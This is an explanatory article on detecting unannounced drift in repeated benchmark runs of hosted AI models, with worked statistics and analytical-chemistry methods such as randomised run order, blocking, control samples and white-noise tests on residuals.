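# Can run-order randomisation and white-noise tests detect silent drift in repeated evaluations of hosted AI models?

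## What varies when the same benchmark is run repeatedly on a hosted model?

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's servers. Users' programs send requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), but users cannot inspect the system behind it. Researchers test how capable or safe such a model is with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. Many run the benchmark again later, because developers want to know whether an application will still work next month, and regulators whether last year's assessment still describes the product on sale.

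If a benchmark score changes between runs, either the model changed or the difference is due to chance. Analytical chemists face a similar problem because their instruments drift over hours and days. Two of their practices, measuring samples in random order and checking the residual errors for patterns, might also work for AI evaluation. Whether they do depends first on how much a score varies when the model hasn't changed.

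As a running example, suppose an evaluator sends all 500 items (questions or tasks) of a benchmark to the same hosted model every day for 30 days, under the same model name and with the same settings, and records the share of correct answers. Each pass through the items is a run and gives one score, so the month yields 30 scores and 15,000 marked answers. The average score is 50%. The model scores 51.0% on day 12 and 48.6% on day 13, and the evaluator wants to know whether anything changed between those two runs.

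### What a model's name fixes

The model itself can vary between runs, depending on whether the evaluator requests a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a model version that the provider offers as fixed, traditionally with a date in its name. An alias is a name that may point to different versions over time. OpenAI, for example, offers the alias "gpt-5.5" and the snapshot "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". Google repoints its "latest" alias with every new release of a model variation, after two weeks' notice by email, so an evaluator who used that alias and missed the email could test two different models in one month without knowing it.

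A date in a model's name is no longer a reliable way to tell a snapshot from an alias. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a dateless name from before Claude 4.6 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, whereas from Claude 4.6 onwards the dateless name is itself the snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page likewise lists a single undated name as the default snapshot.

Even a snapshot's behaviour can change over time. Anthropic promises not to update the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the configuration behind an existing name, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, and that such updates occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Google says its stable models "usually don't change".

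The definition of silent drift therefore has to reach beyond the weights. It is any unannounced change over time in the distribution of a hosted model's outputs under an unchanged name, whether gradual or sudden. The cause may be:

- new weights, after further training;
- a new system prompt, the provider's own instructions placed ahead of the user's text;
- lower numerical precision, which saves memory and money by storing each weight in fewer bits;
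- different routing, so that requests go to other machines or other variants of the model;
- new serving software.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) similarly treat two APIs as equivalent only if, for each prompt, both have the same distribution of responses. They do not try to distinguish between causes, because any systematic difference can break an application or spoil a replication.

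Announced changes do not count as silent drift. OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* that it sped up the software serving GPT-5.2 in February 2026 without changing the weights. Any resulting shift in the outputs would have been silent drift if OpenAI had not announced the change. Differences between individual answers do not count either. A model that words its answer differently on two days has not drifted if each wording was as likely on one day as on the other. A benchmark score reflects only one aspect of the output distribution, the chance of a correct answer, so it does not change if drift makes a model wordier or more deferential but no more or less often right.

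### Where ordinary noise comes from

Most of the day-to-day variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. Raising the temperature, $T$, makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the most likely token. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest logit. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unusual draw early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer.

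Hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness. The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, a slight difference can change which one the model chooses. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a widely used serving program, also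 names varying batch sizes as the largest source of this variation.

Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, but at the next one, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The lab then rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a small speed test with another model, the improved deterministic version took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software finished in 26. Only whoever runs the server can make this change, so the evaluator in the example cannot. Chauvin and colleagues add that successive requests to a commercial API are likely to run on different processors, which is another source of small numerical differences.

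Rounding differences are awkward to treat as noise in a daily series because they can vary with server load, even though there is no obvious reason for them to favour right answers over wrong ones. Load presumably follows the hour and the day of the week, and all 500 items in a run share the same load if the evaluator sends them within a few minutes.

### How noisy is a single run?

Both sources of noise have the same consequence for scoring: item $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of a correct answer where one might have expected a fixed result. Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The variance of that outcome is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest, at 0.25, for an item the model passes half the time, and zero for an item it always passes or always fails. A run score is the average of $N$ such outcomes. If the outcomes are independent of one another, their variances add, and dividing the sum by $N^2$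 gives

$$\text{Var(run score)} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{\mu_w}{N},$$

where $\mu_w$ is the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the items, the average within-item variance.

Many people would instead reach for the pooled binomial formula, $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/N$, which needs only the average score $\bar{p}$. It treats every answer as a toss of the same coin. But items differ in difficulty, and a line of algebra shows what the formula does with the difference:

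$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \mu_w + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the $p_i$ from item to item. The second term is no part of run-to-run noise when the items stay the same. Suppose a model always passes 250 of the 500 items and always fails the other 250. Its score is exactly 50% every day, yet the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

The binomial formula is appropriate for comparing models' general ability. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from which questions were sampled. He objects to error bars built from prediction noise alone because most people who compare models care about general ability, not performance on 500 particular questions. He is right for that purpose, but drift monitoring only checks whether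 the same model still behaves the same way on the same items, so data noise does not contribute.

How large the difference between the formulas is depends on how sharply items divide into easy and hard. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured it. They gave 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode to 16 models from five providers, five times under each of two prompts, and had the site's own judge mark all 15,840 solutions. The useful summary is the intraclass correlation,

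$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w},$$

the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. Under the more detailed prompt its median was 0.744, across the 14 models that ran under comparable settings. The raw results give the same picture: averaged over all 16 models, 79.7% of problems ended in five passes or five fails. As an error bar for a fixed benchmark, the pooled binomial interval was a median 1.96 times too wide, and for one model 4.5 times. (As an error bar for performance on new problems, the same interval was about half as wide as it should have been.)

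In the running example, the mean score is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the intraclass correlation is 0.744, the within-item variance is (1 − 0.744) × 0.25, or about 0.064. Dividing by 500 items and taking the square root gives a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points (between five and six items), compared with 2.2 percentage points from the binomial formula.

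So the fall from 51.0% to 48.6% means very little. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, √2 times that of a single run, so a gap would have to reach about 3.1 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if nothing changed for a month, the best and worst daily scores should differ by about four to five points. The binomial formula would raise the threshold for two runs to 6.2 points, and an evaluator who relied on it would dismiss a real five-point drop as chance.

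A published experiment of the same size gave a result close to the calculation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several models ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems that a model solves by reading files and running commands. They accessed one of the models, Devstral-2, through the hosted API of its maker, Mistral. With their own simple control program, it averaged 63.5%, with scores from 61.8% to 65.0% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with the 2.2 points predicted by the binomial formula. With a different control program, it scored 34.9% and the standard deviation rose to 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread for any of the models. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the difference between 1.1 and 1.5 may be partly chance.

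These figures will differ for other benchmarks and models. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and one set of coding problems that split fairly cleanly into solved and unsolved; a higher temperature or more items of middling difficulty would raise the within-item variance. Even in their data, that variance ranged from 0.011 to 0.087 between models, which on 500 items would mean standard deviations from 0.5 to 1.3 points. The standard deviation also depends on the number of questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives three runs per benchmark. Almost 90% of its results varied by less than a point, but the mean standard deviation was 3.1 points on a benchmark with only 100 questions, where the expected figure would be 2.5 if the within-item variance were 0.064. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting in images, the standard deviation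 over three runs ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. This thirteenfold range overstates the real differences, because with three runs in each of 18 combinations of model and condition, equal noise everywhere would produce a ratio of about eight between the largest and smallest estimates. Kimi K3's figure is still too far above the rest to be due to chance.

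An evaluator does better to measure the noise floor (the variation between runs when nothing has changed) than to use a figure from elsewhere. Keeping the marked answers, estimating $p_i(1-p_i)$ for each item from its repeats, where $p_i$ is the item's pass probability, and averaging the results is much steadier than taking the standard deviation of a few run scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 items and five runs, the variance of the estimate based on run scores was about 500 times that of the item-level one. Drift also has little effect on the item-level estimate. If every item's pass probability fell by two percentage points halfway through the month, the average within-item variance would rise from 0.064 to 0.0641, while the standard deviation of the 30 run scores would rise from 1.1 to 1.5.

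All of this depends on the fragile assumption that the items in a run succeed or fail independently. If something that affects a whole run, such as server load or a cache of stored results, gave the items an average correlation of only 0.002 with one another, the variance of a 500-item score would double. Zhou and colleagues name caching and serving drift as possible violations of independence but did not measure either, and they sent their requests in bulk jobs whose processing order they could not see. The figure of 1.1 points is therefore the noise in a series whose items are independent. The rest of the running example uses it as the unit for every change, so a lasting drop of two points counts as 1.8 units.

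## How do analytical chemists keep instrument drift from spoiling their results?

Chemists can rarely assume that their measurement errors are independent, because their instruments change slowly with use. The simplest way to stop this drift from distorting a comparison is to randomise the run order, the order in which they take measurements.

### Why instruments drift

Many of the examples come from high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC). A pump pushes a dissolved sample through a column, a tube packed with fine particles. Different compounds travel at different speeds, so they reach the detector one after another. The detector is often a mass spectrometer, which gives molecules an electric charge and sorts them by their mass-to-charge ratio.

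Vander Heyden, Nijhuis and colleagues point out in *Guidance for Robustness/Ruggedness Tests in Method Validation* (2006) that all HPLC columns age, and that some readings shift as they do. *Experimental design and optimisation (2)* (2006), a brief from the Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee, gives further causes of drift: the laboratory warms up during the day, solutions absorb carbon dioxide from the air and change in acidity, and detectors change in sensitivity. In a mass spectrometer, residue builds up on the ion source, the part that charges the molecules. For *Signal-Corrected LC–MS/MS Approaches in Amino Acid and Biogenic Amine Profiling* (2026), chemists analysed 91 dark chocolates in a 120-hour sequence with no break for cleaning. They measured the same control mixture repeatedly, and its signal fell progressively.

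Instruments wear, get dirty and warm up gradually, so each measurement has nearly the same drift error as the one before it. If the error grows by one unit per measurement, it differs by one unit between consecutive measurements and by a hundred units between measurements a hundred places apart. Repeating a measurement straight away therefore doesn't reveal the drift, and averaging the two results doesn't remove it.

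### Twelve measurements in two orders

The Analytical Methods Committee explains randomisation with a small experiment. A chemist wants to know how three solvent mixtures, A, B and C, affect resolution, a measure of how cleanly the column separates two compounds. The chemist measures the resolution four times with each mixture to estimate the random error.

Suppose that the solvents are in fact equally good and that the instrument drifts upwards by one unit per measurement, so the first reading is 1 unit too high and the twelfth is 12 units too high. If the chemist finishes with one solvent before starting the next (AAAABBBBCCCC), the average errors for A and C are

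$$\bar{A} = \frac{1+2+3+4}{4} = 2.5, \qquad \bar{C} = \frac{9+10+11+12}{4} = 10.5.$$

C appears 8 units better than A, although the two do not differ. Taking more measurements in the same pattern increases the bias, which would reach 16 units with eight measurements per solvent.

The usual error bar doesn't reveal the drift either, because it depends on the scatter within each solvent's readings, and four consecutive readings differ very little. Their variance is 5/3, so the standard error of the difference between A and C would be √(5/3 × (1/4 + 1/4)), or 0.91. The false difference of 8 units would look real, at almost nine standard errors from zero.

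Now suppose the chemist draws the order at random. There are 34,650 ways to arrange four As, four Bs and four Cs, all equally likely. For every arrangement that favours C there is a mirror image, with A and C swapped, that favours A by the same amount, so the expected bias is zero. The error in any one experiment depends on the draw. The numbers 1 to 12 have a variance of 13 (dividing by 11, one less than their number, which allows for the fact that A and C can't occupy the same position). The difference between the averages of two randomly chosen groups of four then has

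$$\text{Var}(\bar{C}-\bar{A}) = 13\left(\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{4}\right) = 6.5, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{6.5} \approx 2.55.$$

The committee drew the order CAACBBBABACC, which puts A at an average position of 5.75 and C at 7, leaving an error of 1.25 units. A draw can produce a much larger error, but only two of the 34,650 possible arrangements produce the full 8 units, one in each direction.

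Random order also corrects the standard error. Each solvent's readings now come from all parts of the sequence, so the drift increases the scatter within each solvent, and the standard error the chemist calculates is, on average, close to the true 2.55. The chemist may miss a small difference between solvents but will rarely report a false one.

Randomisation leaves the drift at full size in every reading. The chemist sees a noisy experiment and cannot tell from the three averages where the noise came from. Finding the drift takes a separate step, such as subtracting each solvent's average from its readings and plotting the results in run order. Randomisation also protects only comparisons. The average of all twelve readings is 6.5 units too high in any order, which matters to an evaluator who follows the score of a single hosted model and has no equivalent of solvents A and C to compare.

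Drift can hide a real difference as well as create a false one. In *On the importance of block randomisation when designing proteomics experiments*, Burger, Vaudel and Barsnes (2020) simulated ten patients on a placebo and ten on a treatment that slightly raised the level of a protein. The simulated instrument gradually lost sensitivity. When the placebo samples went first, this loss almost cancelled the treatment's effect. When the samples ran in random order, the measured difference between the groups was close to the true one, with extra scatter in the measurements.

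### Blocking and balanced orders

A random order can be unbalanced by chance. If the chemist took three measurements a day in the order the committee drew, all four of solvent B's measurements would fall on the second and third days. A common response is to redraw until the order looks balanced, but Burger and colleagues object that other laboratories can't easily reproduce this and that it may introduce its own biases.

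They and the committee recommend blocking. The chemist divides the experiment into blocks, such as days, runs every solvent in each block and randomises the order within it. If A, B and C are each run once a day for four days, A and C are one place apart two-thirds of the time and two places apart otherwise, so the average squared difference is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Averaging the difference over the four days gives a standard deviation of √(2/4), or 0.71 units, compared with 2.55 for a fully random order.

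Blocking also lets the chemist subtract differences between days before comparing the solvents. The Analytical Methods Committee gives an example using the statistic F, which is the variation between solvents divided by the remaining variation. When the differences between days were subtracted, F was 5.43, above the 5.14 needed for significance at the 5% level. When they were counted as part of the remaining variation, the same twelve readings gave an F of 3.75, below the 4.26 needed.

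The same readings contain a hint of drift. The average resolution rose each day, from 1.317 to 1.323, 1.337 and 1.353. The committee tested for any differences between days and found none significant (F was 2.34, and the threshold 4.76). A test for a steady rise gives an F of about 6.8, above its threshold of 5.99. Choosing that test after seeing the rise makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but a chemist who expects instruments to drift steadily could have chosen it in advance.

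Vander Heyden and colleagues use "blocking" in a nearly opposite sense, to mean taking all the measurements at one setting before any at the other, which chemists sometimes do for practical reasons. This has the same problem as the run order AAAABBBBCCCC, and they recommend at least a minimal check for drift whenever anyone does it.

If the drift is steady, a suitable fixed order cancels it completely. In the order ABC CBA ABC CBA, every solvent has an average position of 6.5, so a drift of one unit per measurement adds the same amount to all three averages. The table compares this order with the others for the same drift.

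| Method | Example | Error in C minus A | Standard deviation over all such orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solvent after another | AAAA BBBB CCCC | 8 | 0 (the error is always 8) |
| Random | CAAC BBBA BACC | 1.25 | 2.55 |
| Random within each day | ACB ABC CBA CAB | 0 | 0.71 |
| Balanced | ABC CBA ABC CBA | 0 | 0 |

The balanced order cancels drift completely only when the drift follows a straight line. If the error grew with the square of the position and reached the same 12 units at the end, the comparison of A with C would be off by half a unit. If the error instead jumped by 12 units after the second measurement, the comparison would be off by 3 units.

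Chemists have studied balanced orders mainly for ruggedness tests, in which they slightly vary several settings of a method, such as temperature and acidity, to see which ones affect the result. In *Influence of the sequence of experiments in a ruggedness test*, Vander Heyden, Bourgeois and Massart (1997) ran these tests in different orders to examine the effect of drift, which an ageing column can cause. Drift could distort the estimated effects of several settings, by an amount that depended on the order and on the size of the drift relative to the real effects.

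Balanced orders protect the estimates for individual settings by moving the drift into the interactions, where one setting's effect depends on another. Chemists often assume that the real interactions are negligible and use their apparent size to estimate random error. Drift inflates that estimate, so a real effect has to be larger to count as significant. Vander Heyden and colleagues also tried correcting the results with repeated measurements at the method's standard settings. The estimated effects were then similar in every order, but the correction required more measurements.

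The 2006 guidance includes a related method for a common twelve-measurement design that can test up to eleven settings. Chemists usually test fewer and fill the remaining positions with dummies, imaginary settings that change nothing. A drift of one unit per measurement would produce no false effect in the first position but one of 4.7 units in the sixth. Vander Heyden and colleagues therefore assign the dummies to the positions that drift affects most, and say chemists should then leave those dummies out when estimating random error.

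### Measuring the drift with control samples

To measure drift rather than just spread it evenly, a chemist needs a control sample, which is a material of known, stable composition measured at intervals. Since the material doesn't change, any lasting change in its reading comes from the measuring process. For *Untargeted Metabolomics Reveals Regional and Cultivar-Associated Metabolomic Variation in Soybeans* (2026), chemists mixed equal amounts of all their extracts and measured the mixture after every ten samples.

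In bracketing, the chemist measures a control or standard before and after a group of samples and estimates the drift in between. The formula in the 2006 guidance draws a straight line between the two readings. If $p$ samples lie between the controls, the corrected value of the $i$-th sample is

$$y_i^{\text{corrected}} = y_i + c_{\text{start}} - \frac{(p+1-i)\,c_{\text{before}} + i\,c_{\text{after}}}{p+1},$$

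where $c_{\text{before}}$ and $c_{\text{after}}$ are the control readings on either side and $c_{\text{start}}$ is the first control reading of the whole experiment. Suppose the control reads 100 at the start and 113 after twelve samples. For the fifth sample, the estimated control reading is (8 × 100 + 5 × 113)/13 = 105, so the chemist subtracts 5 units.

The correction assumes equal time between measurements and a steady drift between controls. If the instrument instead jumped by 13 units between the third and fourth samples, the controls would still read 100 and 113, so the corrections would be the same. They would make the third result, which was right, 3 units too low and leave the fourth 9 units too high. More frequent controls reduce the number of results affected, because a jump distorts only those between the controls on either side of it.

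Chemists who take many control readings can fit a trend to them. *Clinical lipidomics reveals high individuality and sex specificity of circulatory lipid signatures* (2025), a study of fats in blood, measured 1,086 samples in 13 batches and took 143 readings of a reference plasma. The chemists corrected the drift between batches with a separate straight-line fit for each lipid. Of the 782 lipids they eventually kept, 102 met their limit for reproducibility only after this correction. *Validation of a multiplexed and targeted lipidomics assay for accurate quantification* (2022) used a simpler method. The chemists spread sets of calibration standards evenly through several days of measurements and calculated each result from the nearest set. For one lipid, this reduced the variation between repeated measurements from 25% to 12.6% of the average.

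Chemists can also add a known amount of a reference substance, called an internal standard, to every sample. In *Evaluation of Filter Types for Trace Element Analysis in Brake Wear PM10* (2025), chemists compared four internal standards with bracketing by a single calibration standard. The methods recovered between 87% and 93% of the expected amounts on average, with no significant difference, so the chemists chose bracketing, which was simpler and avoided contamination from the added substances.

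No control corrects every change in an instrument. *Constrained randomization and multivariate effect projections improve information extraction* (2015) notes that sensitivity can drop suddenly and that compounds with different chemical properties can behave differently in the same instrument. A control therefore has to respond to the instrument's changes in the same way as the samples do.

### Drift in a hospital laboratory

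Wilkes, Whitlock and Williams (2021), in *A data-driven approach for the detection of internal standard outliers*, measured drift in routine clinical work. They collected their London laboratory's records of 105 batches of vitamin D tests and 55 batches of tests for prednisolone, a steroid drug. Staff had added an internal standard to every sample, a copy of the target compound with some heavier atoms. The copy behaves almost identically to the target, but a mass spectrometer can tell them apart. Every sample received the same amount, so the standard's signal should have stayed roughly constant throughout a batch.

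The researchers expressed each signal as a percentage deviation from the average for the batch's calibrators, the samples of known concentration, and fitted the model

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the deviation for sample $j$ in batch $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is that sample's position in the batch. The slope $\beta_1$ is the drift per position, $u_i$ shifts a whole batch up or down, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual, which the other terms don't explain. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines effects common to all batches ($\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$) with one that varies between them ($u_i$). The researchers used a robust version, which gives less weight to extreme values, because the records probably included some of the faulty samples they wanted to learn to detect.

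| Internal standard | Slope per position (95% interval) | Standard deviation between batches | Standard deviation within batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin D3 | 0.118 (0.098 to 0.138) | 12.9 | 12.0 |
| Vitamin D2 | 0.192 (0.168 to 0.215) | 11.3 | 13.0 |
| Prednisolone | −0.164 (−0.297 to −0.036) | 10.1 | 6.1 |

The vitamin D signals rose during a batch, while the prednisolone signal fell. For vitamin D3, the drift from one sample to the next was a hundredth of the scatter within a batch, far too small to notice by comparing neighbouring samples. Over 85 patient samples, the most in any vitamin D batch, the drift added up to 10 percentage points for vitamin D3 and 16 for vitamin D2. Wilkes and colleagues suspected residue on the ion source or overnight changes in room temperature, but they didn't test either explanation.

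The drift did little harm to the prednisolone results because the laboratory calculates concentration from the ratio of the target's signal to the internal standard's, and drift that affects both equally cancels out. Control samples at the beginning, middle and end of the prednisolone batches showed no significant drift in concentration. However, the drift did undermine the laboratory's checks for faulty samples. Fixed limits, such as 50% either side of the calibrators' average, are too strict at one end of a drifting batch and too lenient at the other, so the researchers replaced them with limits that follow the trend.

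Their model gives every batch of a test the same slope. That describes an instrument's usual behaviour well, but if a batch drifted unusually fast or jumped halfway through, the departure from the line would appear in that batch's residuals.

### Random order followed by a check for trend

Producers of reference materials combine randomisation with a search for drift. They divide a material into hundreds or thousands of bottles and have to show that the bottles have nearly the same composition. If the composition changed while they were filling the bottles, the last bottle would differ from the first. A chemist who measured the bottles in the order of filling couldn't distinguish such a change from instrument drift. An international standard, ISO Guide 35, therefore recommends a random measuring order or a test for trends over time, as Thompson explains in *Is your ‘homogeneity test’ really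 useful?*

In *Test for ‘sufficient homogeneity’ in a reference material* (2008), the Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee asks laboratories to select at least ten bottles at random, analyse two portions from each in random order and then check the results for non-random features. If a laboratory finds any, it discards the whole dataset and starts again.

Mazoua, Meeus and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre followed a similar procedure for a DNA reference material that laboratories use in testing animal feed. They filled 1,800 vials at each of three concentrations. From each set they chose 14 vials, spread over the whole filling sequence, and measured each one six times in random order. They then checked the results for a trend in the measuring sequence, which would indicate instrument drift, and for a trend in the filling sequence, which would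 indicate real differences between vials. The random order let them separate the two, because it mixed vials filled early and late throughout the measuring sequence. They found no significant trend of either kind.

That result rules out only fairly large drift. With 84 measurements, a straight-line test has an 80% chance of detecting a steady drift that totals about 1.06 times the standard deviation of a single measurement. The repeated measurements had a standard deviation of 4.0% at one concentration and 8.5% at another, so the test would have had that chance only if the drift reached about 4% at the first and 9% at the second.

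The same two steps apply to calibration, in which chemists measure known concentrations to learn how an instrument responds. Suppose an instrument loses 1% of its original sensitivity with each measurement, and a chemist measures concentrations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in that order. The response to concentration $c$ is then proportional to $c(1 - 0.01c)$, which is a curve, even though the instrument's response at any one moment is a straight line. *Harmonised guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis* (2005), published by the OIV, the international wine organisation, recommends measuring each concentration at least twice, in random order, and then looking for patterns in the residuals from a straight-line fit.

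Thompson reports that departures from strictly random order are "not uncommon" in homogeneity tests, and that he often sees a trend or a sudden step when he arranges the results by bottle number or by order of analysis. He finds that a simple graph of the results in each order reveals many of these problems immediately, and he recommends confirming them with a significance test.

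## How does a white-noise test on residuals work?

Significance tests for leftover patterns usually compare the residuals with white noise, a series with constant mean and variance whose values at different times are uncorrelated.

A residual is what remains of a measurement after subtracting the value expected under a fitted model. Suppose an evaluator runs a benchmark once a day for ten days and gets scores of 71, 70, 72, 71, 70, 68, 67, 69, 68 and 67 per cent. If the hosted model never changed, the best estimate for every day is the average, 69.3, and the residuals are

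$$+1.7,\ +0.7,\ +2.7,\ +1.7,\ +0.7,\ -1.3,\ -2.3,\ -0.3,\ -1.3,\ -2.3.$$

If the scores differ only through independent noise, a high score on one day does not make a high score on the next day more likely. Drift that lasts longer than a day does make it more likely, because neighbouring days share most of the same error.

### Autocorrelation

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with itself shifted by a number of steps, called the lag. For residuals $e_1, \dots, e_n$ with an average of zero, the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is

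$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-k} e_t\, e_{t+k}}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}.$$

At lag 1, the evaluator multiplies each residual by the next one and adds up the nine products, which gives 15.01. The ten squared residuals add up to 28.10, so $r_1$ is 15.01/28.10, or 0.53. White noise would give a value near zero, and a series that alternates between high and low would give a negative value.

Definitions differ slightly. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (Romano and Tirlea, 2020) uses the average product instead of the sum, which gives 0.59 for the same scores. The difference disappears in long series, but an evaluator with ten scores should check which formula the software uses.

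### Three tests on the same ten scores

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the residuals are not correlated over time. It then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

The Durbin-Watson test has the null hypothesis that the lag-1 autocorrelation is zero. It compares the differences between neighbouring residuals with the residuals themselves:

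$$d = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n} (e_t - e_{t-1})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}.$$

$d$ is about 2 if neighbours are unrelated, falls towards 0 if they are alike, because the differences are then small, and rises towards 4 if they alternate between high and low. In a long series $d$ is close to $2(1-r_1)$, as JDemetra+'s *Durbin-Watson test* shows. For the ten scores, the squared differences add up to 18, so $d$ is 18/28.10, or 0.64. The approximation gives 0.93 because it ignores the extra weight that the first and last values have in a short series. The older von Neumann ratio uses averages where Durbin-Watson uses sums. It equals $d \times n/(n-1)$, or 0.71 here, and carries the same information.

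The Ljung-Box test covers several lags at once. Its null hypothesis is that the first $m$ autocorrelations are all zero, and its statistic is

$$Q(m) = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

In a long white-noise series, $Q$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $m$ squared independent standard normal values. With one lag, the ten scores give 10 × 12 × 0.285/9, or 3.80, just under the 5% threshold of 3.84. The evaluator has to choose the number of lags, and Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, complains that there is very little practical advice on how to choose it. MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test* suggests roughly the natural logarithm of the series length, which is about two lags for ten scores and three for thirty. The lag-2 autocorrelation of the ten scores is 0.28, so $Q$ with both lags is 5.00, below the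 5% threshold of 5.99. Detecting a score that followed the day of the week would take at least seven lags and a much longer series.

The runs test ignores the size of the residuals and looks only at their signs. It counts streaks of consecutive values on the same side of the average. Statisticians call such a streak a run, which has nothing to do with a run through a benchmark. The null hypothesis is that the signs come in random order. With $n_1$ positive and $n_2$ negative residuals, the expected number of streaks and its variance are

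$$\mu = \frac{2n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}+1, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2n_1n_2(2n_1n_2-n_1-n_2)}{(n_1+n_2)^2(n_1+n_2-1)}.$$

*A Cost‐Effective and Scalable Machine Learning Approach for Quality Assessment*, a study that measured the composition of maize kernels with infrared light, gives these formulas and a normal approximation for cases where both counts exceed ten. Ten scores are too few for the approximation, but the exact probability can be counted directly. Five positive and five negative signs can be arranged in 252 orders. Only two of these have just two streaks, and one of them is the observed order, with all the positive signs first. The probability of so few streaks is therefore 2/252, or 0.008. The expected number is six.

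### Shuffling as a test for short series

Standard reference tables are of limited use for ten scores. The chi-square threshold for the Ljung-Box test assumes a long series, and Mark and Workman's column in Spectroscopy (2005) repeats a textbook warning that the Durbin-Watson test needs at least 15 values to give meaningful results.

A permutation test makes its own reference distribution from the data. The evaluator:

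1. calculates the statistic, such as $d$, for the scores in their true order;
2. shuffles the scores at random and calculates it again;
3. repeats this, say, 9,999 times;
4. takes as the p-value the share of all 10,000 orders, including the true one, that give a value at least as extreme.

If the runs differ only by independent noise of constant size, every order of the same ten scores was equally likely, so the test is exact for a series of any length. Across all orders, $d$ averages exactly 2, with a standard deviation of 0.58. The observed value of 0.64 is 2.3 standard deviations below that average, and by a normal approximation, about 1% of orders would give a value that low.

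The guarantee holds for independent values, and uncorrelated values need not be independent. For example, the scatter might be large one week and small the next, even though the direction of each day's error is unpredictable. Romano and Tirlea show that the permutation test can then reject far more than 5% of series whose lag-1 autocorrelation is zero, and can even lead to the conclusion that a negative correlation is positive. They correct this by dividing the autocorrelation by an estimate of its own standard error before comparing it with the shuffled values. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the runs behave like independent repeats can use the simpler version, since runs with spells of larger scatter don't behave that way either.

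### Why the results disagree

Looking at the ten scores, many people would simply compare the first five with the last five. The averages are 70.8 and 67.8, and the pooled variance within the two halves is 0.7, so a t-test gives

$$t = \frac{70.8-67.8}{\sqrt{0.7\left(\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5}\right)}} \approx 5.7.$$

| Test | Result | Value for comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ljung-Box, two lags | 5.00 | 5.99 (5% threshold) | 0.08 |
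| Ljung-Box, one lag | 3.80 | 3.84 (5% threshold) | 0.051 |
| Durbin-Watson, by permutation | 0.64 | 2 (average over all orders) | about 0.01 |
| Runs test, exact | 2 streaks | 6 (expected) | 0.008 |
| t-test, first five against last five | 5.7 | 2.31 (5% threshold) | 0.0005, if the date was fixed beforehand |

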